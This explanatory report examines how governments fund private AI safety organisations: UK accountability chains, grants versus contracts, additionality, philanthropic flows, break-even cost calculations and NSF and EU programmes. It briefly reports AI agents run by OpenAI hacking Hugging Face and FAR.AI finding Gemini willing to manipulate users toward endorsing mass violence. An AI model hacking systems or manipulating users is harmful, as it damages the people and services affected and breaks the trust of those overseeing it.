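# Public money for private AI safety organisations: how it is awarded, controlled and judged

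## Who receives public money for AI safety, and who answers for it

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network to a model that pursues goals its makers never intended. The companies that build the models do much of this work, and government institutes do some. Private AI safety organisations do the rest. These are bodies outside government, for profit or not, that research, test or build protections against such harm. Philanthropists funded most of this private work in its early years. Governments have since begun to fund some of it, mostly through grants of a few hundred thousand pounds. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed far more, up to C$300 million, to a single laboratory in Montréal.

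### The recipients

The Montréal laboratory is LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. Its researchers are building "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and constrain other AI systems that act on their own. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero became a nonprofit to stay "insulated from market and government pressures". That aim is slightly at odds with having two governments as major backers.

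Other private organisations do different work. METR, a nonprofit in California, tests AI models to measure how long and how difficult a task they can finish without help. The Institute for Law & AI is a think tank that produces legal and policy analysis. Gray Swan is a company that sells security testing and protective software for AI models. These three are examples of types of organisation, and may or may not hold government grants. An organisation's legal form matters to a funder. A company may sell what the public paid it to invent, so ownership of the results has to be settled beforehand. A nonprofit has no shareholders to reward, but it may also have no owner to hold it to account.

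Unlike these bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute is part of the state. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate (an internal division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. DSIT's research plans give it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. Most of what it does with that money is its own work as a government laboratory, but it also makes grants to outsiders. Germany has decided to set up an institute of its own. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal decision to 8 June 2026 and describes the institute's scope as unsettled.

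In practice, a minister can give a directorate new instructions, move its staff or close it. The minister's powers over a private laboratory are limited to those provided by the law and the funding agreement.

### From the vote to the laboratory

Suppose that a nonprofit wins £100,000 from the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which awards grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security. The money comes from a budget that Parliament approves. *Managing Public Money* (2025), HM Treasury's rulebook for central government spending in the UK, rests on the old principle that ministers may spend only what Parliament has authorised. Every year each ministry submits a request called an Estimate, which Parliament approves in a Supply and Appropriation Act. A £100,000 grant is too small to stand out in an Estimate. For 2026–27 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)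 sought £242.3 million more for day-to-day spending than in the year before, largely for digital government services. Members of Parliament vote on the ministry's budget and its purposes, not on the grant to the nonprofit, and ministers answer to them for how the money is used.

The Treasury must also consent, which it mostly does in advance by setting a limit below which a ministry can decide alone. DSIT's limit is £300 million of capital spending over a project's whole life, so the Treasury does not review ordinary research grants. But anything novel, contentious or likely to set a precedent needs the Treasury's explicit approval, even if it costs nothing.

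One named person in the ministry, the accounting officer, is responsible for its spending. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore defined the accounting officer, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Finance* (2025), as the person "whom Parliament calls to account for stewardship of its resources". At DSIT this is the permanent secretary, Emran Mian, the ministry's most senior civil servant. In DSIT's accounting officer system statement (2026), Mian accepts personal accountability to Parliament for regularity (the spending is lawful and authorised), propriety (it meets the standards of conduct Parliament expects) and value for money. If the accounting officer objects to a policy on such grounds, the minister can still direct the officer to go ahead.

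The AI Security Institute is part of DSIT, so its managers answer to Mian through the ordinary civil service hierarchy. Some other funders operate at arm's length from the ministry. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays private teams through its Safeguarded AI programme, has its own board and its own accounting officer, who is formally responsible to Parliament for the agency's funds. Arm's-length bodies handled £9.0 billion of the £12.8 billion that DSIT budgeted for grants in 2025–26. Within the ministry, any grant with a whole-life cost above £10 million has had to go before a special assurance board since April 2025, and any grant above £40 million also needs the approval of the investment committee. A British award as large as LawZero's would have to pass both reviews, but the £100,000 grant is too small to need either, so the officials who run the programme are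 the main check on it.

The laboratory then signs a grant funding agreement and is accountable to the funder under its terms. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears, and only after the laboratory has reported on its milestones, the agreed results on which the next payment depends. Because the laboratory spends the money before recovering it, the funder can penalise it quickly and easily by declining to pay. Payment in arrears is hard on a small nonprofit without reserves, which may be why the institute allows one advance payment in exceptional cases. Recipients must also attend regular progress meetings and report against financial and other measures.

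If the laboratory spends £30,000 of its grant on rented computers, the supplier answers to the laboratory under their contract. The supplier owes the ministry nothing directly unless the grant agreement requires the laboratory to write the ministry's rights into its own contracts. Large sums can go to suppliers. LawZero, for example, intends to set up dedicated computing capacity in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

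The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, externally audits the accounts of ministries and public bodies and examines selected areas of spending for value for money. According to HM Treasury, these value-for-money reports may not question the merits of policy, so the auditor can report that a ministry ran an AI safety programme badly but not that it should never have had one. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of members of Parliament, may then call the accounting officer to a hearing.

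Money can also pass through more organisations than this. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute C$1 million, through the research organisation CIFAR, to a British-led fund called the Alignment Project. Seven months later, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) presented C$1 million as CIFAR's commitment to the same fund, for four Canadian projects at up to C$165,000 a year each. The two announcements almost certainly refer to the same C$1 million, which would fund the four projects for about a year and a half at the full rate. The researchers presumably report to CIFAR, which reports to the Canadian institute, whose minister answers to the Canadian Parliament. The British institute that leads the fund does not answer to that Parliament.

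### Accountability and transparency

The DSIT statement describes ministers' duty to Parliament as one "to account, and be held accountable". To account is to explain what one did and why, and to be held accountable is to face somebody who can act on that explanation by stopping a payment, recovering money, dismissing a director or refusing the next grant. From here on, "accountability" means a duty to explain combined with somebody else's power to impose consequences. It always runs between particular parties, so any question about whether a laboratory is accountable must specify to whom and for what.

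Transparency means only that outsiders can get information. It is not a form of accountability, although people often treat it as one. An invented case shows why the two differ.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry gives £3 million to a nonprofit, Lantern Lab, by direct award, meaning that it picks the recipient without an open competition. It pays the whole sum on the first day, under a two-page letter that gives the purpose as "research on safe AI". Lantern publishes its accounts, salaries, board minutes, code and failed experiments. In the second year, these records show that Lantern has dropped the hospital safety tests it had talked about and put £1.2 million into a chatbot, with safety features, that it hopes to sell. After a journalist reports this, a member of Parliament asks the minister about it, and the minister replies, truthfully, that Lantern has broken no condition of its award.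 The ministry has no payments left to withhold. The letter contains no clause for recovering money and no audit right, which is the legal power of a funder or state auditor to inspect a recipient's books and work. Lantern's directors choose their own successors. The minister may have to explain the letter to Parliament, but Lantern itself answers to nobody for how it spent the money.

An organisation can publish very little and still be closely accountable. A laboratory that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon has good reason to keep most of its results private, but its funder can hold it to account by reading the full results and ending the grant if necessary. Publication helps only when someone has the power to respond. For example, a funder that missed a failure may learn of it from a newspaper and act on it.

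### Grants, contracts and two tests of spending

A grant is public money given for a stated purpose, without the funder buying a product or service for itself. The Australian Department of Finance defines it as a payment, possibly with conditions, that helps the recipient achieve its own goals while serving a government policy, and excludes procurement from the definition. A contract is a form of procurement, in which the government buys a defined product or service under purchasing rules. In the UK, those rules require competition wherever possible. A ministry that wants 200 security tests run on a model before the tax office uses it should sign a contract, while a grant fits if the ministry wants a laboratory to invent better tests for everyone. Plenty of AI safety work falls between the two, and the Scottish Government's *Annex 3 grant funding and procured goods and services contracts*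 says that in practice the line may not always be clear.

Canada also uses contribution agreements, which are conditional awards that the government pays against agreed costs or results and can audit. A Canadian grant has fewer conditions once the recipient has qualified for it. The federal register, the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, gives the agreement type for each entry. One award to a recipient in Munich, for AI tools in public services, is listed as a "Contribution", with a line on the results the government expects.

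A pooled fund is one grant programme into which several governments, companies or charities pay. The Alignment Project is the main example in AI safety. Pooling makes a bigger programme possible, but it also makes it harder to tell whose money a laboratory has received. According to the UK government's press release for the February 2026 awards, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, £5.6 million of some £27 million, about a fifth, came from OpenAI. Other companies and charities had also paid in, so it would be wrong to call the whole £27 million public spending.

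Value for money means making the best use of public resources to achieve the intended result. Auditors usually divide it into economy, efficiency and effectiveness. For a laboratory that tests AI models, economy is whether it paid a fair price for computing time, efficiency is how many sound tests it got for each pound, and effectiveness is whether the tests made anybody safer. An auditor can judge economy from invoices, but effectiveness is far harder to judge because the intended result is often that a disaster does not happen.

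Additionality is the share of the funded work that would not have happened without the public money. If a laboratory runs ten experiments on a grant and a charity would have paid for six of them anyway, the additionality is 40%, and the grant has partly replaced the charity's money. In its launch announcement for the Challenge Fund, DSIT gave priority to innovations "that would not be realised without this support". Applicants have a strong incentive to claim that their work meets this description, and the officials who read the claim cannot observe what would have happened without the grant.

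### The main known flows

Press coverage often treats promising, awarding and paying public money as the same event. A government promises money when it announces a commitment, awards it when it settles on a recipient and a sum, and pays it when the money leaves its account, which may be many months later under an agreement in arrears. LawZero (2026) announced a "commitment of up to" C$300 million, so the figure is the maximum promised. The AFP report *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, published by Unternehmen-Heute, puts Germany's half at €100 million, for work at LawZero's new German site.

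The smaller British figures also need care. The £5 million in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* is the size of the programme at its launch, before any grants were awarded. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026), on the website of a grant-search business, gives the total of about £4 million for the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which support research on the risks of AI in settings such as hospitals and power grids. Twenty grants at the maximum of £200,000 make exactly £4 million, so this total may well be a ceiling too. For the Alignment Project, the table uses the later figure from the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* site, which replaces the £15.9 million announced at the 2025 launch. Canada's C$1 million is probably part of that later figure, so the rows do not add up to a total,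 and none of the amounts is a record of money paid.

| Funder | Recipient or programme | Amount | Year | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany | LawZero | up to C$300m | 2026 | promised | LawZero |
| UK AI Security Institute with other governments, companies and charities | Alignment Project, over 60 projects | over £27m, partly private money | 2025–26 | awarded | AI Security Institute |
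| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project | C$1m | 2025–26 | promised, projects chosen | Brooks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Challenge Fund | £5m | 2025 | promised | Government Technology |
| UK AI Security Institute | Systemic AI Safety Grants, 20 projects | about £4m | reported 2026 | awarded | Cummings |

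## Deciding whether taxpayers should pay at all

Supporters of using taxes to fund private AI safety organisations usually give three reasons. Safety knowledge benefits many people who never pay for it, so private buyers fund too little of it. AI developers would not suffer all the harm from a disaster, so they spend too little on preventing one. Testers may judge developers too leniently if they depend for income on those developers, or on donors who own shares in them. Supporters conclude that the state is the natural funder. Each step can be disputed, and a minister who accepts them all still has to find out whether a particular grant would fund work that would not have happened anyway.

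### Knowledge that anyone can use

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the provider cannot easily shut anyone out. Some safety research fits that definition. For example, Percy Liang of Stanford University created Cybench, a set of tasks that measures how good an AI model is at hacking. Any government or company can now run Cybench on a new model, whether or not it helped to pay for the tasks. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped to fund the work. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says there is also "often little commercial incentive" to produce public data on advanced models.

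Companies have their own reasons to pay for much safety work. Gray Swan's customers buy its software because it protects them, and a developer gains directly from making its own models reliable enough to sell. A ministry that funds such work may be giving companies something they would have bought anyway. The public-good argument applies only to results that the recipient will share, such as published tests, data and methods.

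The public-good argument is also awkward for a national government. A test that Canada pays for protects Germans and Americans too, so each government can save money by waiting for another to act. One solution is joint funding, in which each government can make its share conditional on the other's. Private donors can also fund public goods. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, sees "a huge space for philanthropy to fund these public goods" before governments are ready to regulate (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

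### Harm that developers would not pay for

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion trains a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $3 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $3 billion, but the shareholders cannot lose more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $2 billion would be worthwhile for society but not for them. Competition makes this worse. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whom Gilson (2026) interviewed, calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that its rivals will race whatever it does, so it may as well race too.

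But this is at least as good an argument for charging developers as for charging taxpayers. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund into which each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million a company, which is close to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the testers. Five such companies would contribute a total of $50 million to $250 million a year.

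Liability law is a third possibility. If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to buy good testing, and insurers could offer lower premiums to those that did. Koivula and Tlaie concede that insurance will be hard to arrange, because one AI failure could hit many customers in many countries at once. Liability is also limited, as in the example above, because a court cannot collect $3 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion.

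The objection that developers should pay seems right to me in principle for tests of a particular company's model, just as car owners pay for inspections and listed companies pay for audits. It is weaker for early research that no developer has asked for. Relying on developers also leaves practical gaps, because a voluntary fund lasts only as long as its members want it to and a compulsory levy needs a law. Canada could tax AI sales within its borders, but it would struggle to tax a training run in Texas. Taxpayers' money can fill such gaps until a levy exists. Even with a levy, a government has to decide who gets the money and on what terms, so most of the problems of public grants remain.

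### Who pays the testers

Brundage (2026) observes that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. More scrutiny helps only if the people doing it are free to report bad news. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. An AI tester can have similar reasons to be lenient. It may rely on one developer for repeat business, or its staff may hold shares in a developer or hope to work for one.

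METR tries to avoid this by refusing money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models for its tests. It also takes public money from the UK's AI Security Institute, one of its supporters, and from the European AI Office, which pays it for technical assistance.

Donors can have financial stakes in AI companies too. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned article that gets some of its figures wrong, lists other ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company's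 staff in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who funds many safety organisations, led an early investment round in Anthropic. The article reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants. These ties raise concerns about incentives, but there is little evidence of actual bias in AI testing.

Public money would reduce dependence on such donors, but governments have interests of their own. A ministry seeking investment from AI companies may not welcome a damning report on one of them. Some public programmes, such as the Alignment Project, also include company money. Even with a grant, METR and other testers still need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model, unless the law requires the developer to give them access.

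### What philanthropy already pays for

Additionality depends on what donors would do without the grant, and donors are giving far more than a year ago. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a small grant-making platform, lists thirteen funders and estimates what each gives to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025, US$ million | Expected 2026, US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
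| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | about 32 | about 138 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. The donors' combined figures are rough, because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and Coefficient's 2025 figure seems to include a fund for other catastrophic risks. The direction is still clear, as the total more than triples from 2025 to 2026 while Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to about 54%. The whole commitment to LawZero, somewhere above US$200 million, is about a tenth of what these donors expect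 to give in 2026.

Individual private grants are also now as large as those that only governments could once have made. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI models that may not cooperate. A technically strong laboratory with a plan that Coefficient likes therefore has a good chance of finding the money privately, and a public grant to it may lead to little additional work.

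The main shortage may be of capable people rather than money. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they had not received good applications to fill many critical gaps. If capable people are scarce, a new public fund may mostly bid up their salaries or move them between projects. A government adds more if it brings its own expert staff, who can find teams that Coefficient has missed.

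Dependence on a single private donor is an argument for public funding. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists the larger gifts to Epoch, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress. Of about $50 million in gifts with a stated amount, about $48 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient. An organisation that depends this heavily on one donor can be put in crisis by that donor's decision to stop giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from tax filings that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while its expenses in 2024 were $2.9 million. Redwood survived on its reserves.

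Coefficient says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, and that a dollar from another funder can therefore release about a dollar from Coefficient's main backer. A public grant to such an organisation could raise its budget by more than the grant, but officials should ask for written confirmation of this.

Far more private money may be on the way. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the donations linked to the company at about $144 billion at the share price of 23 November. That sum covers a fund that holds 5% of the company, shares that employees have pledged to charity, and the company's matching gifts. Every $10 change in the share price changes the total by about $16 billion. The total excludes the pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their shares,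 worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's listing document describes that pledge as "voluntary, revocable".

AI safety will probably receive only part of these billions, because the donors' interests range from global health to animal welfare. Anthropic has announced no timetable for paying out its fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Some of the money will go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing it on. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told AsiaOne that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

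The new money also has a drawback for testers. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. METR's rules bar it from accepting any gifts from Anthropic's employees. For a tester with such rules, public money could have high additionality even in a year when donors are giving billions. For a general research laboratory, additionality may be high now and much lower by 2028, which is a reason not to promise many years of money at once.

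### Whether officials choose well

Sceptics of public funding also say that governments pick badly. Berger told Smith that state AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and a ministry without experts will find it hard to tell a good proposal from one that is merely well written. Donors are also faster. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. A British government grant above £10 million has to go before an assurance board.

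It is harder to tell whether donors choose better. Coefficient admits it was slow to see the growing value of technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, announced and then publicly withdrew one of its 2026 recommendations. The head of the company that runs its grant rounds said the process had "created confusion and uncertainty". Private donors are free to make such mistakes because the money is their own.

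Some choices also belong to the state, even if it isn't good at making them. The European AI Office has to enforce rules on AI models that manipulate people. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the office lacked the capacity to do the necessary tests, so the charity gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both research nonprofits, for work that the office needs. Strictly, public money would add little here, since a donor did pay. But a regulator that relies on gifts for its basic duties can lose that funding at any time, and neither the office nor the public chooses the donors. I would rather taxpayers paid for this than for almost anything else in the field.

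### The break-even calculation

Most of these disagreements can go into one short formula. Let C be the grant and m the extra economic cost of raising each dollar in tax, which arises because taxes discourage some work and investment. The grant then costs society C(1 + m). Let L be the loss if the disaster happens, A the additionality, and r the amount by which the whole project lowers the probability of the disaster. Only the additional part of the project counts, so the expected benefit is r × A × L. Setting benefit equal to cost gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in probability at which the grant pays for itself:

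r = C(1 + m) / (A × L)

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose C is C$300 million, the most that LawZero could receive, m is 0.2, A is 0.6, and L is C$3 trillion, roughly a year of Canada's economic output. The cost is then C$360 million, and A × L is C$1.8 trillion. Dividing the cost by A × L gives 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, so the project breaks even if it lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.02 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.98%.

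If A is only 0.1, because donors would have paid for nine-tenths of the work, the project has to lower the chance by 0.12 points, or about 1 in 830. Additionality can also change over the life of a grant. If the government pays C$100 million a year for three years, and A falls from 0.8 to 0.3 to 0.1 as new donors arrive, the average is 0.4 and the break-even for the whole project is 0.03 points. Judged year by year, the first year's work has to lower the chance by only 0.005 points, but the last year's by 0.04.

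The officials also have to decide whose losses to count. If they count only harm to Canadians, they should include only Canada's half of the cost. If they count harm to everyone, L is much larger, and the grant partly pays to protect people in other countries.

Passing this test does not show that the grant is the best use of the money, because the formula compares it only with doing nothing. Other needs may well come first. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work has influenced many technology donors, hopes the new AI fortunes will go towards ending extreme poverty, and a finance minister will think of hospitals. These uses can be compared in the same units. If a government values preventing one death at C$10 million, again an illustrative figure, preventing 36 deaths is worth C$360 million. A vaccination programme that prevents 100 deaths for that money is a better buy than an AI project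 that only just breaks even, and its results are much easier to check.

### Jones's estimate

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the methods of ordinary safety policy to the risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

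In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The risk comes due once, at the end of a period of some years. Spending lowers it with diminishing returns, and part of it remains however much people spend. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the probability of extinction, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries low values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so even these values justify spending nearly 2% of income.

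The full model assumes a 1% risk over ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of output | Risk that remains |
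|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

He also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

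People who think the risk is overstated can therefore accept Jones's method and reject his conclusion. If the starting risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at the baseline, the best amount to spend is nothing. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, but those estimates are opinions. Even someone who gives no weight to extinction has reasons to pay for work on other harms, such as hacking by AI agents. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Redwood helped to investigate.

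The weakest part of the model is the effect of spending, which nobody has measured. Jones therefore assumes a range, from no effect to almost complete success. His result also covers total spending by governments, companies and donors, and does not show which projects are any good. Gilson reports Jones's minimum as 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year. The philanthropy in Manifund's list comes to about 0.6% of that. If Jones's assumptions are roughly right, the gap suggests that the world spends too little on the problem, but it does not show that any particular laboratory is worth funding.

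### Why a very large loss settles so little

L can be large enough to outweigh everything else in the break-even formula. The table holds C at C$300 million and m at 0.2, and all its inputs are illustrative. The last row values about 40 million Canadians at C$10 million each.

| Loss, L | Break-even if A = 0.6 | Break-even if A = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| C$30 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 8 |
| C$3 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 830 |
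| C$400 trillion | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 110,000 |

Counting all eight billion people in the same way lowers the figure for A = 0.6 to about 1 in 130 million. No official can tell a project that lowers the risk by 1 in 130 million from one that does nothing, so nearly any applicant who mentions extinction would pass, including two applicants whose plans contradict each other. Counting future generations too makes L larger still. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that this kind of reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that democratic governments therefore cannot base policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

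A large L also magnifies mistakes about whether a grant raises or lowers the risk. Safety research can make AI systems more powerful, an effect called capability spillover. Epoch says that many of its projects "may help advance the state of the art". If a grant lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 through better safety methods and raises it by the same amount through faster progress, its value is zero however large L is.

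So the applicant has to supply evidence for r, most clearly by breaking it into steps. Suppose the research has a 10% chance of producing a method that works, developers have a 20% chance of adopting it, and the method, if adopted, removes 5% of a 1% risk. Multiplying these invented figures gives an r of 1 in 100,000. With A = 0.6, the project falls short by a factor of 20 if the loss is C$3 trillion, but passes by a factor of almost seven if the loss is C$400 trillion, although nothing about the research has changed. An official who sees the steps can at least question the 10% and the 20%, and ask what the applicant's earlier work achieved.

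Sometimes a safety organisation can show what its work changed. Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI, reports that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini model willing to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is evidence that a developer changed a model, not that anyone was saved from violence. It is still much better than a claim to reduce the risk of extinction that doesn't explain how the work would do so. Even results like this need care, because the same model can get different scores on the same test when the testers do not record the conditions. Before paying, a funder should ask for a before-and-after measurement that somebody else can repeat.

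## Choosing the route: grants, contracts, computing time and pooled funds

A ministry paying for AI safety work must choose a legal form for the payment. Suppose it has £1 million for tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Under a contract, officials can specify the tests, keep them secret and refuse to pay for bad ones. Under a grant, the laboratory designs the tests, usually owns them and will probably want to publish. A prize would cost little until somebody built a good test, but only teams with savings could afford to enter.

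The table gives the usual position for each route. Individual agreements can differ, especially on who owns the results.

| Route | Who sets the work | Who usually owns the results | What becomes public | How the funder can stop paying | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Recipient, within the funder's call | Recipient | Recipient, sum, often a summary of results | Withhold later instalments, if any | Open-ended research |
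| Contribution agreement | Recipient, within agreed costs and results | Recipient | Recipient, sum, expected results | Reject claims for costs outside the agreement | Large or long programmes |
| Contract | Government | Government, or supplier with a licence to government | Supplier and price; the product may stay secret | Reject work that misses the specification | A defined test, tool or report |
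| US cooperative agreement | Recipient and agency together | Recipient | Recipient and sum | Withhold later instalments | Research that needs government staff or data |
| US "other transaction" | Negotiable | Negotiable | Often little beyond the award | Usually by milestone | Prototypes from firms that avoid ordinary federal contracts |
| Prize or staged challenge | Government sets the goal, entrants choose the method | Entrant | Rules and winners | Pay nobody who misses the goal | A goal that judges can measure |
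| Free computing time | Laboratory, within an approved project | Laboratory | Sometimes only the project's name | Switch off access | Teams with staff but no machines |
| Equity stake | Company's directors | Company | Size of the stake | Decline to invest again | Companies with something to sell |
| Intermediary or pooled fund | Intermediary, or the pool's members together | Final recipient | Final recipients only if somebody names them | Stop paying the intermediary, which may hurt every project | Many small awards |

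### A grant programme with a private donor

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic science, ran a grant programme for AI safety with Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for AI systems whose designers could support their safety claims with rigorous evidence. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $800,000 for three years or $1.5 million for four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, equal to a quarter of the planned total.

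Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the cost, but NSF alone decided which proposals to fund. Open Philanthropy could observe the reviews, read them without the reviewers' names and receive the project reports. Its staff could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. The donor's influence probably came earlier, in the choice of subject, since NSF described the programme as building on the partners' "joint goals".

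NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round. Two of them involved the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, December 2023). Several projects dealt with robots, self-driving cars or power grids, and one at Harvard dealt with generative AI such as ChatGPT. Companies could not apply. Nonprofit research laboratories could, but every recipient on NSF's list was a university or, in one case, a university's research institute. Only Harvard, Princeton and Pennsylvania are private, so hardly any of the money reached the kind of independent organisation that now dominates private AI safety work.

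The last deadline for NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme passed in January 2024, and the programme is now marked as archived on its web page. Some of the research continues. GrantEngine, a grant-search site, lists a partnership award of up to $400,000 that appears to run until July 2027.

NSF controlled the recipients mainly through reports. Researchers had to submit annual and final reports and a public summary, which NSF posts unedited. If a report is late, NSF holds up any further instalments and the researchers' other pending applications. These were standard grants, in which NSF commits the whole sum at the start, so the delay to other applications was the more serious penalty. That delay matters to a professor who depends on NSF, but not to a small nonprofit that doesn't plan to apply again.

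### A contract for safety tests

The European Commission's AI Office must enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It needs particular tests to do this, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids to supply them. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the value as €9.08 million when the tender was first announced. By July the estimate was €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on a Romanian tender site. Both figures predate the awards.

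The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. For each type of risk, the contractor runs workshops with the AI Office, builds tests, writes a standard procedure for reporting results and briefs officials on new models.

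The Commission is to keep the new tests private. Secrecy makes sense because a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it. Academic grant recipients, whose careers depend on publishing, would have good reason to resist this condition.

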